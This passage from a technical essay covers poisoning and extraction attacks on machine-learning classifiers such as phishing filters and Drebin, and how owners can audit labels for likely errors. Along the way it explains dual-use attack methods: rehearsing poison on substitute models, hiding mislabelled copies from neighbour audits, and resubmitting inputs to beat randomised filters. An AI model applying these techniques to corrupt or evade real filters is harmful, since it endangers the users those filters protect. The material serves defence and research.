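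In August 2026, *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* removed a different bottleneck, the step that groups the boundary points an attacker has found. This made label-only extraction several orders of magnitude faster on fully connected networks and on LeNet-5, a small image classifier. These methods need precise control over the network's numerical inputs. An attacker who can submit only emails or apps usually lacks that control, because another program first converts each item into features.

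The best-documented extraction of a deployed security product used a much simpler leak, the spam scores that Proofpoint's email protection software added to message headers. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) records that anyone who collected those scores could build a copycat model and use it to write emails that scored better. AVID reports that the researchers who built the copy used it to get past the live system.

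Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the flaw's severity as low. The company explains that the researchers had modelled an interim score from one spam engine, and that the product did not use this score directly to block mail. It also maintains that a newer engine is not susceptible because it updates in real time and separately for each recipient. Customers could remove the scores from their headers without reducing the product's effectiveness. The case shows that extraction worked on a commercial filter, but not how much harm it could do, because neither NIST nor Proofpoint reports how many malicious emails got through. The attack involved disguising finished messages rather than poisoning the filter's training data.

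### Rehearsing poison on a substitute

An attacker cannot tell from a copy of the current model how it will behave after its next training run. To test candidate poison, the attacker therefore adds it to a substitute model's training data, retrains the substitute and checks whether its output for the chosen target has changed.

Suciu and colleagues measured how often such a rehearsal predicts the real result, using a clean-label attack that they designed, called StingRay. One of their targets was Drebin, an Android malware detector that uses a linear SVM and 545,333 features. In each of 1,717 attempts, the attacker wanted the detector to miss one malicious app, and could add up to 425 harmless apps, 0.5% of the training set, each altered to share some features with the target. The table compares the share of attempts that succeeded on the attacker's substitute with the share that succeeded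 on the real detector:

| What the attacker lacked | Success on the substitute | Success on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| 80% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| The training algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| The SVM's settings | 38% | 35% |
| 90% of the training apps | 69% | 27% |

Hiding features reduced the attack's success more than hiding anything else in the table. It also misled the attacker. With 20% of the features, an attacker would have expected 79% of attempts to work, but only 3% did. Suciu and colleagues explain that a substitute trained on so few features approximated the detector very poorly. The attacker was probably overconfident because the substitute lacked many of the suspicious features that made the real detector classify the target as malware, so the target seemed easier to move across the boundary.

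Hiding features from the attacker made little difference on an image classifier. The researchers attacked a neural network that sorted small pictures into ten categories, and hid features by cropping the borders from the attacker's copies. The attack succeeded on 70% of 100 targets when the attacker knew everything, 63% with 39% of the pixels hidden, and 71% with 66% hidden. With 100 targets, differences of this size could easily be chance.

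Suciu and colleagues suggest that the outer parts of a picture are less specific to it than the rest. Neighbouring pixels also tend to be similar, and the main object is often near the centre, so an attacker who can see only the middle of a picture still has most of the useful information. Secrecy might have helped more if the researchers had hidden the centre of each picture instead of the border. By contrast, a hidden permission or web address in an app may have no similar feature that the attacker can see.

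The value of hiding features depends on the attack and the model as well as on whether the inputs are pictures or apps. The same researchers also tested an evasion attack, which alters the input at test time instead of the training data, on a network that reads handwritten digits. Cropping the images' borders cut the attack's success from 80% to 3% with 32% of the pixels hidden, and to 7% with 62% hidden.

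These 2018 experiments are good evidence that missing features can make a substitute model unreliable for rehearsing an attack, but they do not establish how well secrecy would protect a real pipeline. Drebin's features are public, so the researchers simulated secrecy by leaving some out of the substitute. Their attacker did not try to infer the missing features or query the detector, as an extraction attacker would. The large effect was also measured on only one linear detector and one collection of apps.

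StingRay is also a clean-label attack, but some label-flipping attacks don't need to be tested beforehand. When the criminal group in the phishing example marks its own messages "not phishing", the provider's software calculates all their features, including the secret ones, and stores them with the false label. The group can therefore poison the filter without knowing what the features are.

### Features the attacker cannot change

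Leverage, the part of the feature set that the attacker can change, can limit even an attacker who knows the entire model. In the filter with the hidden reputation feature, the lowest possible log-odds for a sender with a poor reputation is −2 + 3 − 0.5 = 0.5, so a phisher who knew all the weights but could not improve the sender's reputation still could not get a message through.

In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) study the same calculation from the point of view of someone refused a loan. For a linear classifier, their program finds the easiest permitted change that would reverse the decision, or proves that none exists. They note that features people cannot change may make a model harder to manipulate, but may also leave an honest applicant with no way to get approved. In the phishing example, a legitimate sender with a poor reputation would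 have the same problem. A model's owner could use the program to check which attackers a set of unchangeable features would stop, and which honest users it would leave unable to reverse a decision.

StingRay also succeeded less often when the attacker could change only some features. On Drebin, an attacker who knew everything succeeded in 50% of attempts when able to change any feature, but in only 32% when limited to features from an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components. The manifest supplies about 40% of the features. When the attacker also had only a tenth of the training apps, these success rates fell to 27% and 16%.

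The gap was larger on a system that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach, partly from whether their computers appear on blacklists of malicious activity. The attacker wanted to hack an organisation without triggering a warning. In the first scenario, the attacker had compromised one blacklist and could affect many organisations' records on it. In the second, the attacker had broken into a few organisations and could affect their records on every blacklist. The attack succeeded 5% of the time in the first scenario, where the attacker had less leverage over the features, and 63% of the time in the second. The scenarios also differed in how many organisations the attacker could affect, so leverage may not account for the whole difference.

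Images were again an exception. When the attacker could change only 25% or 50% of a picture, the attack succeeded on 70% and 71% of targets respectively, about the same as with full control. With 75%, it succeeded on 78%. Suciu and colleagues suggest that the restriction made the poisoned pictures less conspicuous as a group. An owner who wants to limit an attacker's leverage should therefore test which features the attack needs, not just count how many the attacker cannot change. Based on the Drebin results, Suciu and colleagues recommend drawing features from unrelated sources, so that an attacker who controls one source cannot change the others.

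### Knowing the training data

An attacker may know every feature and the general pattern of the data but not the particular examples in the training set. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) proved that this missing knowledge can matter. Its *data-aware* attacker sees the clean training set before choosing the poison. Its *data-oblivious* attacker knows the training algorithm and the exact probability distribution that generates the data, but must choose the poison before the owner draws the training set.

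The proof covers feature selection by LASSO, the method that discards features by setting their weights to zero, on data drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The attacker adds $k$ examples of limited size and wins if LASSO then selects a different set of features. For any $k$ and any two probabilities $\varepsilon_1<\varepsilon_2$ between 0 and 1, there is a problem of this kind in which

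$$\Pr[\text{best data-oblivious attack wins}]\le\varepsilon_1\quad\text{and}\quad\Pr[\text{some data-aware attack wins}]\ge\varepsilon_2$$

An irrelevant feature in a training set may, by chance, correlate with the labels so well that a few poisoned examples will make LASSO select it. If there are 1,000 irrelevant features and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being this fragile, the probability that at least one is fragile is $1-0.995^{1000}$, or 99.3%. A data-aware attacker can look for a fragile feature, but a data-oblivious attacker has to guess, and each guess has only a 0.5% chance of being right. The attacker can't strongly influence every feature at once because the size of the added examples is limited.

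Deng and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with 300 artificial examples and 500,000 features. An attacker with no access to the training set needed many more poisoned examples on average. On two noisy sets of genetic data, even an attacker who knew half the examples could not identify the most fragile feature. On images of handwritten digits, which are less noisy, knowing a much smaller share of the examples was enough to help the attacker.

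The theorem proves only that a gap can exist. In the malicious PDF experiment by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, seeing the real training data gave the attacker little advantage. That attacker wanted to raise the error rate rather than get one fragile feature selected, and the detector had far fewer features, so an accidental weakness was less likely. The Drebin results fall in between. An attacker with 8,514 of the real training apps succeeded in 27% of attempts, compared with 21% for an attacker with the same number of separately collected apps.

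## Deciding which features to make public

Hiding features from the attacker made a poisoning attack on Drebin far less successful, which seems a good reason to keep features secret. But people other than attackers also want to know which features a model uses.

An analyst checking a training message labelled "legitimate" can see that the label contradicts the evidence if the record shows that the message claims to come from the bank, links to a two-day-old domain and asks for a password, but not if the record holds only 768 numbers from a neural network. People affected by the filter need some of the same information. A small business whose mail the filter blocks may find that the provider has recorded its ten-year-old domain as two days old, but only if it knows that the filter uses domain age. Outside auditors need to know the features too. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing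 Responsible AI*, note that disclosure can expose an unfair system and help the owner of a fair one prove that it is fair.

The analyst who checks labels works for the provider, so the features must be documented but need not be public. The provider can document every hand-built feature for its own staff and decide separately what to tell outsiders.

An attacker can also learn from disclosure what to imitate, such as links to older domains. Honest people adapt too. *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that a model gives debt a weight of −10 and savings a weight of +5. The applicant uses $20,000 of savings to halve a $40,000 debt, which raises the score because each dollar of debt counts twice as much as a dollar of savings. This isn't necessarily gaming, since someone with less debt may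 be more likely to repay a loan. An old domain, however, does not make a phishing message more legitimate. Before publishing a feature, an owner should ask whether people who change it also change the outcome the model is meant to predict.

### Secrecy and Kerckhoffs's principle

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that secrecy can help a system that is already well protected, because attackers have to spend time finding out how it works. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, since this gives owners a false sense of security and stops outsiders from finding and reporting flaws.

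People can also work out secret rules by observing the decisions they produce. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, cite a press report about a lender in Africa that scored applicants by their phone use. A fraudster studied its decisions for several months with 30 SIM cards, worked out the rules and took $30,000 in one day. Many owners therefore combine secrecy with regular retraining, but this can fail too. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, retraining kept switching between two bad rules. Each looked accurate on the latest data but failed once people adapted to it.

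The standard reply to the case for secrecy dates from 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the same point: "The enemy knows the system being used". In modern ciphers the only secret is the *key*, a short random number that users can replace if it leaks.

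Kerckhoffs's principle works well for some parts of a labelling pipeline. An owner can tell annotators that 10% of their items are test questions, keep secret only which items those are, and replace any that leak. The principle is also a good reason to test defences against an attacker who knows everything, as NIST recommends.

The comparison with ciphers is weaker for the features of a learned model. A provider can generate a new key in a second, but it may never find another feature as informative as domain age. A feature may also become less useful once it is published, whereas a good cipher does not. *Goodhart's law* holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, because people game it. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful just because its details are public. They still see important benefits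 in disclosing what a model optimises, since nobody can fully analyse the model without knowing that.

Training data also makes a model harder to review publicly than a cipher. Experts can examine a cipher's design without reading the messages it protects, but a model's behaviour depends on its training data, so an auditor who sees only the code will miss most of what matters. Publishing the data could expose private information and would give a poisoner the training examples to practise on.

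Public scrutiny makes software safer only if people study the software and the developers fix the flaws those people find. If someone discovers that phishers can easily imitate a feature, the provider may have no way to fix that flaw.

### What disclosure cost in a Kenyan experiment

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight ran a field experiment in Nairobi to measure how much accuracy an owner loses by disclosing a rule, an amount that Goodhart's law does not predict. They first reported the experiment in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). They gave 1,557 smartphone owners an app that recorded more than 1,000 aspects of phone use, much as digital lenders' apps do. Financial regulations prevented real loans, so the researchers paid participants according to what a model predicted about them.

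The experiment ran in weekly rounds. In control weeks, the app recorded normal behaviour. In other weeks, the researchers paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, to find out how much people would change it for money. In the last stage, they offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the model classified the user as, for example, a high earner. They randomly chose who saw only this offer and who also saw the exact formula, which they wrote in everyday language and presented with sliders for trying out different behaviours (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026, online appendix).

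The researchers used the single-behaviour weeks to build a rule that allows for gaming. Suppose a rule with one feature pays $\alpha+\beta x$. Person $i$ would normally do $\bar{x}_i$ of the behaviour, and changing it to $x$ costs them $\tfrac{c_i}{2}(x-\bar{x}_i)^2$ in effort. They gain most by choosing

$$x_i^*=\bar{x}_i+\frac{\beta}{c_i}$$

The estimated cost $c$ was about 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. At half a cent per action, the formula predicts about 14 extra texts a week but only one extra call.

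If everyone sent 14 extra texts, the owner could simply subtract them. The difficulty is that people differ. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. A high score may then identify people who are good at gaming the rule instead of people with high incomes. An ordinary model fits its weights to normal behaviour, $\bar{x}_i$. The *strategy-robust* rule fits them to the behaviour that the rule itself will cause, where $y_i$ is the true answer:

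$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(y_i-\alpha-\beta\big(\bar{x}_i+\tfrac{\beta}{c_i}\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

For income, the ordinary rule used outgoing calls, outgoing texts and incoming texts. The robust rule cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three quarters and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were harder to change. The table gives the typical error in the payments (the root mean squared error), averaged over all the characteristics that the researchers tried to predict:

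| Rule | Normal behaviour | Paid, formula secret | Paid, formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.66 | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.74 | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23% (with a standard error of about six percentage points) and the robust rule's by 11%. Björkegren and colleagues emphasise that switching from a secret ordinary rule to a disclosed robust one raised error by 9.3%. When both rules were public, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, it was 5% lower, which could easily be chance.

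These percentages may not apply to other systems. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so even the secret rules predicted poorly. Each rule also used at most three behaviours, which made the formula easy to follow and therefore easy to game.

The experiment also did not involve label poisoning. Participants changed their behaviour when judged by a finished rule, so the 23% is not an estimate of how much disclosure would help a poisoner. How hard a feature is to change matters to a poisoner who has to alter examples, as in label spoofing or a clean-label attack, but not to one who only flips labels.

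An owner could drop the features that are easy to change. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this and found that it made rules harder to game but lost useful information. For example, a phone's average battery level was among the best predictors but was also easy to change. Reducing the weight on such features worked better than removing them.

Owners who can't run a field experiment could ask people to guess the costs. The researchers asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for money. The guesses correlated only loosely with the measured costs (0.30). In simulation, an income rule based on the guesses still achieved about 80% of the improvement from using the measured costs. The guesses made no real difference to the rule for intelligence.

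### Disclosing only part of a model

An owner could publish only the families of features, such as "links", "message text" and "sender history", and keep the exact measurements and weights private. The Kenyan experiment did not test this compromise, because participants saw either the whole formula or none of it. Its results do suggest that ordinary users are bad at guessing a rule. Without the formula, only 39% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75% when people could see it.

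An attacker who knows a logistic model's exact features can calculate its weights from a handful of confidence scores, so hiding the weights achieves little if the filter gives out scores. Publishing only feature families makes that calculation harder but is less useful to honest people. A small business that saw only "sender history" would not learn that the provider has its domain's age wrong.

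Another option is to keep some informative features out of the main model and use them in a second model whose answers outsiders never see. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, tested this on five data sets, including 11,055 web pages described by 46 features. They trained the main model on a random half of the features. A simulated attacker then submitted inputs, saw only whether the model accepted them, and used those results to generate more inputs.

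On the web pages, leaving out half the features reduced accuracy from 93.1% to 89.4%. The main model was still fooled by 99% of the attacks, but a model trained on the hidden features was fooled by only 47%. That share was 32% on two sets of handwritten digits and 65% on mouse movements used to tell people from bots. Hiding features therefore did not prevent the attacks, but the hidden features could have revealed many of them.

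This scheme raises an alarm when the two models disagree, but they also disagree on some honest inputs. If both models were 89% accurate and made independent errors, they would disagree on about a fifth of ordinary pages. Real models tend to make some of the same mistakes, which would lower that figure, but an owner should measure the actual rate before relying on the alarm.

Sethi and colleagues argue that their design respects Kerckhoffs's principle because the attacker knows that the features exist and is wrong only about which ones matter, but this is too generous. The choice of features acts as the key, and although there are about eight trillion ways to choose 23 features out of 46, an attacker does not have to guess the right one, because copying a genuine page in every respect the attacker can control will also match many of the hidden features. The experiment also covers only attacks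 on a finished model, and a flipped training label would corrupt both models.

Sethi and colleagues also tested a filter made of 50 models, each using a random half of the features. If 80% of the models voted to accept an input, the filter accepted it with 80% probability. This reduced the attack success rate by an average of 22.9%. The attacker then submitted each test input five times and kept only those that the filter accepted every time. An input with an 80% chance of acceptance passes all five times with probability $0.8^5$, or 33%, while one with a 99% chance does so 95% of the time. Repeating the submissions filtered out the unreliable inputs and brought the attack's success rate back to within 5.1% of its rate against a filter without randomness.

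Randomness also causes problems for honest users, since the filter would reject a genuine message one time in five if its chance of acceptance were 80%. An owner could reduce both problems by calculating the "random" choice from the message and a secret key, so that identical messages always get the same result. The owner could replace the key if it leaked, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. An attacker could still send slightly different versions of a message and compare the results.

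**Access for auditors.** Sanderson and colleagues suggest disclosing more to parties that the owner trusts more, and letting a trusted auditor review a system whose details can't be public. They argue for this arrangement but do not test it. An auditor with full access could check whether the phishing filter treats small businesses unfairly, and could inspect the labels as well as the features. A blocked business would still need an explanation of its own case. Phishers can ask for explanations too, so the provider should give explanations only to senders it has verified, and only about their own mail. Thieves could also steal the model from the auditor, so the threat model should include the auditor's copy.

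### What European law requires

EU law already requires some disclosure. As Björkegren and colleagues note, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness. An ordinary phishing filter would not normally count as high-risk.

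Article 13 of the Act requires providers (those who develop a system or have it developed) to make the system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions providers give these organisations must cover the system's accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its input data and relevant information about its training data. The article does not require anyone to publish features or weights.

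Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and explicitly mentions data poisoning. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks intended to manipulate the training data, but the article does not prescribe a method. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs, which could happen if a model retrains on its own outputs.

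Neither article applies yet. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Another law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, explains that the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include both articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay is partly to let companies have the technical standards before the duties begin.

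### A decision for each feature

Because different people need different features, an owner can decide about each one separately. For every feature, the owner should ask who needs it to check a label, audit the system or challenge a decision, and then what an attacker could do with it and at what cost. For the phishing filter, the decisions might be:

| Information | Who needs it | What an attacker gains | Decision |
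|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's list of genuine domains | The bank, its customers and legitimate senders | Little, unless they can get a page onto a listed domain | Publish it |
| Age of a link's domain | Senders whose mail the filter blocks | A reason to pay for older domains | Publish the feature, and let senders correct a wrong age |
| Words that raise the phishing score | Label reviewers and auditors | A free way to lower the score by rewording | Publish only that the filter reads the text |
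| A sender's reputation score | That sender | A way to check whether false reports are working | Give verified senders an occasional summary, never a live score |
| Signals that one person runs several accounts | Anti-abuse staff and auditors | A guide to making fake accounts look unrelated | Restrict it to those staff and auditors |
| Which messages are hidden test questions | The few people who maintain them | A way to pass the tests and mislabel everything else | Keep it secret, and replace any question that leaks |

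## Scoring labels for likely errors

Nobody can check 50,000 messages a week by hand, so a label audit ranks the labels and people check the most suspicious ones first. Dey and Islam's *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* separates an audit into three parts that an owner can choose independently: the features it reads, the score it calculates from them and the cut-off for flagging examples.

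### Features and cut-offs

Many scores depend on which examples have similar features. If an owner takes those features from a neural network trained on the labels under audit, training will already have adjusted them to fit the labels. Once the network has learned to call a mislabelled dog a cat, its features for that picture resemble its features for real cats. A *frozen encoder* avoids this problem. It is a pretrained model that turns examples into features and never trains on the labels under audit. Dey and Islam used DINOv2, a public image encoder, and found that a neighbour-based audit worked far better on its features than on those of one poisoned network, where the audit had been close to chance.

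DINOv2 took 278 seconds to process 50,000 small images, about 8% of the time needed to train the classifier once. The owner can reuse the results in later audits. The approach depends on an encoder that suits the data. DINOv2 was trained on web images much like the test images, and it may not group medical scans or satellite images as usefully.

An owner can flag every example above a fixed score, a set number of the highest-scoring examples overall, or the highest-scoring share of each class. A fixed score does not require guessing how many labels are wrong, but it makes the reviewers' workload unpredictable. Flagging a set number works well when reviewers can check only that many examples. Some scores are comparable only within a class, so with a single cut-off for all classes, most of the flagged examples can come from the wrong classes.

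### Disagreement with neighbours

The simplest score is the share of an example's $k$ nearest neighbours that carry a different label:

$$d(i)=\frac1k\sum_{j\in N_k(i)}\mathbf 1[\tilde y_j\ne\tilde y_i]$$

Here $\tilde y_i$ is the recorded label of example $i$, and $N_k(i)$ is the set of its nearest neighbours. The score assumes that similar examples usually have the same true label and that most labels in any neighbourhood are correct.

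An attacker can break the second assumption with near-identical examples that all carry the same false label. Suppose the audit flags scores above 0.5:

| Examples sharing the false label | $k$ | Neighbours with the same false label | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with one neighbour that happens to agree | 5 | 0 | 4/5 = 0.8 | Caught |
| 5 copies | 5 | 4 | 1/5 = 0.2 | Missed |
| 5 copies | 11 | 4 | 7/11 = 0.64 | Caught |
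| 100 copies | 11 | 11 | 0 | Missed |

Dey and Islam describe flips in the same region as shielding one another, as the TikTok variants probably did against Deep k-NN.

To catch 100 copies at this cut-off, the owner would need $k$ to be at least 199, so that the 99 other copies are a minority of each copy's neighbours. But then the audit would also flag small groups of unusual, correctly labelled examples. In a group of 60 surrounded by another class, each example would have 59 neighbours with the same label and 140 with a different one, which gives a score of 0.70.

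Finding the 20 nearest neighbours of all 50,000 pictures took 36 seconds, and calculating the scores took a hundredth of a second. With $k=20$ there are only 21 possible scores, and in one test 396 examples tied for the highest. An owner with time to review only 100 of them would need another way to choose. One option is to compare each example's average similarity to neighbours that share its label with its average similarity to neighbours that have the strongest competing label.

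### Closeness to class averages

An audit can also compare an example with the average of each class. Let $f_i$ be the example's list of features, scaled to length 1, and let $\mu_c$ be the average for all examples labelled $c$, scaled in the same way. The score is

$$p(i)=\max_c\ f_i\cdot\mu_c\;-\;f_i\cdot\mu_{\tilde y_i}$$

The product $f_i\cdot\mu_c$ measures how similar an example is to the average of class $c$. If a message labelled "legitimate" has a similarity of 0.6 to the legitimate average and 0.8 to the phishing average, it scores the difference, 0.2. An example closest to its own class's average scores 0. In Dey and Islam's tests, about 92% of the pictures scored 0.

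Copies protect each other less well here, because a hundred of them in a class of 5,000 can move its average only about 2% of the way towards themselves. False labels distort the average more when they make up a large share of the class, so Dey and Islam also tested a version that drops the 20% of each class farthest from the initial average and then recalculates the average.

The method assumes that one average represents a class reasonably well. If "phishing" includes fake bank messages and fake parcel notices, their average may resemble neither, and the audit may flag correct labels. However, the method scored 50,000 pictures in less than a tenth of a second and required no neighbour search.

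### Loss on the recorded label

An owner who is already training a classifier can score each recorded label by the model's loss on it, with almost no extra computation. The usual loss is $-\ln \hat p_{\tilde y}$, where $\hat p_{\tilde y}$ is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label. The loss is 0.11 if that probability is 90% and 4.6 if it is 1%.

This score ignores how the model divides the remaining probability. Suppose the recorded label gets 40%. If a single other label gets 60%, the recorded one may well be wrong, but if two others get 30% each, it is still the model's best guess. The loss is 0.92 in both cases. The *logit margin* distinguishes them:

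$$m=\max_{c\ne\tilde y}z_c-z_{\tilde y}$$

The $z$ values are the model's *logits*, the raw scores that it converts to probabilities. The margin is +0.41 in the first case and −0.29 in the second. A positive margin means that the model scores another label higher than the given one.

Both scores assume that a network learns common patterns before it memorises individual mistakes. If training continues long enough, the network may fit the wrong labels too, and their losses will fall. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) got their most consistent results by averaging the model's probabilities over every pass through the data and then calculating the margin. This takes one ordinary training run, plus storage for the saved outputs. However, a hundred copies of an example that all have the same false label form a common pattern, so the network may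 learn that label early.

### Confident learning

Another way to avoid memorised mistakes is to score each label with a model that did not train on it. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, do this in four steps:

1. Split the data into four parts. Train a model on three of them, use it to predict the fourth, and repeat until every example has a set of predicted probabilities. This is *cross-validation*.
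2. For each label $j$, set a threshold equal to the average probability of $j$ among the examples that carry it, $X_j$:

$$t_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\hat p(j;x)$$

3. For each example, find the labels whose probabilities reach their thresholds. If there are several, choose the most probable. If the chosen label differs from the recorded one, count the example as a likely error.
4. Use the counts to estimate how many labels in each class are wrong, and rank the examples by probability or margin.

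The separate thresholds correct for a model that is more confident about some labels than others. Suppose the thresholds are 90% for "legitimate" and 60% for "phishing". A message recorded as legitimate counts as a likely error if the model gives it a 65% probability of being phishing. If a message is recorded as phishing and the model gives it a 65% probability of being legitimate, it does not count as a likely error, even though the model's best guess disagrees with its label.

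For step 4, suppose 1,000 messages are labelled "legitimate". Step 3 assigns 700 of them to "legitimate" and 50 to "phishing", and the other 250 reach neither threshold. The method estimates that 50/750 of the class, or about 67 messages, are mislabelled. The owner could flag the 67 with the lowest probability of being legitimate.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that the method can find every error exactly if the predicted probabilities are accurate enough. But they assume that mistakes are independent and that the probability of a mistake depends only on the example's true class. An attacker who chooses particular examples to mislabel violates that assumption, and cross-validation does not solve the problem. If 100 copies of a mislabelled example are spread evenly over the four cross-validation parts, each model trains on 75 of them before it predicts labels for the other 25.

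Four training runs take most of the computation. The counting takes only on the order of $m^2+nm$ operations for $n$ examples and $m$ labels. An owner can make training faster by fitting a small classifier to features from a frozen encoder, if they are available.

### Influence on a prediction

An influence estimate measures how much a prediction would change without one training example. Retraining without each example in turn would give the exact answer but take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, approximate it with

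$$I(z,z')=-\nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is the training example, $z'$ is the example whose prediction is in question, and $L$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ describes how the loss on $z$ changes with the model's parameters. The matrix $H$ is the curvature of the average training loss, which determines how much the other data limit a change in the parameters. Removing $z$ from $n$ training examples changes the loss on $z'$ by about $-I(z,z')/n$, so a large positive $I$ means that $z$ made the prediction worse.

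If a phishing message gets past the filter, an owner can use this formula to find the training labels most responsible for the error. If there is no suspicious prediction to trace, the owner can set $z'=z$ and rank examples by the size of their *self-influence*. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that a wrong label often has high self-influence because the model has to adjust specifically to fit it, whereas other data support a correct label.

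The derivation assumes a smooth, strictly convex loss and a model trained to the minimum of that loss. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of retraining for logistic regression on handwritten digits. Neural networks do not meet these assumptions, so estimates for them are less certain.

Calculating and inverting $H$ directly takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations for a model with $p$ parameters. With 50,000 examples and a million parameters, that is about $10^{18}$. Koh and Liang's approximation needs roughly $10^{11}$ for one prediction, but self-influence requires a separate calculation for every training example. A cheaper method called TracIn avoids $H$ by adding up the effects of the training steps that used $z$. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) gives the formula:

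$$\text{TracIn}(z)=\sum_{j:\,z\in B_j}\eta_j\,\nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_j)$$

At step $j$, the model has parameters $\theta_j$ and trains on the batch $B_j$ with step size $\eta_j$. The quantity of interest is $f$, such as the loss on one prediction. *f-INE* (2025) compared several methods on handwritten digits with 20% of the labels randomly changed. Its method's recall was only 0.05% higher than TracIn's and 3.83% higher than that of influence functions.

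*Integrated Influence* (2025) points out that randomly mislabelled examples stand out because they differ from each other as well as from correct ones. Many copies of the same mislabelled example do not stand out in this way. Suppose a simple model predicts the average label of a group of ten near-identical messages, all correctly labelled 0. Adding one copy with the false label 1 raises the prediction from 0 to 0.09. Removing that copy would raise the squared error on it from 0.83 to 1, a change of 0.17. With 100 false copies, removing one changes the error on it by only 0.00015.

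Removing all 100 examples would change the error by 0.99, but their individual effects add up to only 0.015. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, warn that ordinary influence estimates can be inaccurate for large groups. Their method accounts for interactions between examples and gave better estimates for linear models, but the owner still has to decide which groups to test.

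### Unusual groups inside a class

All the scores above compare an example with its recorded label. Backdoor researchers developed other methods that use labels only to sort examples into classes, then search each class for an unusual group. The 100 copies that passed the neighbour audit might form such a group, but a single example with a flipped label probably would not.

*Spectral signatures* look for a direction in which a small group differs from the rest of its class. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, train a network on the suspect data and take each example's features $R(x_i)$ from one of its later layers. For each class, they subtract the average $\bar R$, find the direction $v$ in which the features vary most, and score each example by

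$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The method then removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model. The owner has to guess the maximum number of poisoned examples in a class, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With ten classes and a guess of 500, it removes 7,500 examples, even if the data is clean.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if their averages are far enough apart:

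$$\lVert\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poison}}\rVert^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class, and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The required distance is $7.7\sigma$ if 10% of the class is poisoned and $24.5\sigma$ if 1% is. Small attacks are therefore harder to detect, but in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), attacks on models of program code always succeeded, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

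*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes *activation clustering*, which takes features from the network's last hidden layer, reduces them to a few dimensions and splits each class into two clusters. The algorithm produces two clusters even for clean data, so the owner needs a further test to tell whether a class is poisoned. One test checks whether one cluster is much smaller than the other. Another uses the *silhouette score*, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. The test that needs the most computation retrains the network without one cluster and checks whether the new network gives the removed examples their recorded labels.

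*SPECTRE* addresses a weakness of spectral signatures: correct examples may vary most in a direction that has nothing to do with the poison. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, estimate the average and spread of the clean examples with statistics that a few outliers cannot easily distort. They then rescale the features so that clean examples vary about equally in every direction, which makes a poisoned group easier to see. Each rescaled example $h_i$ gets the score

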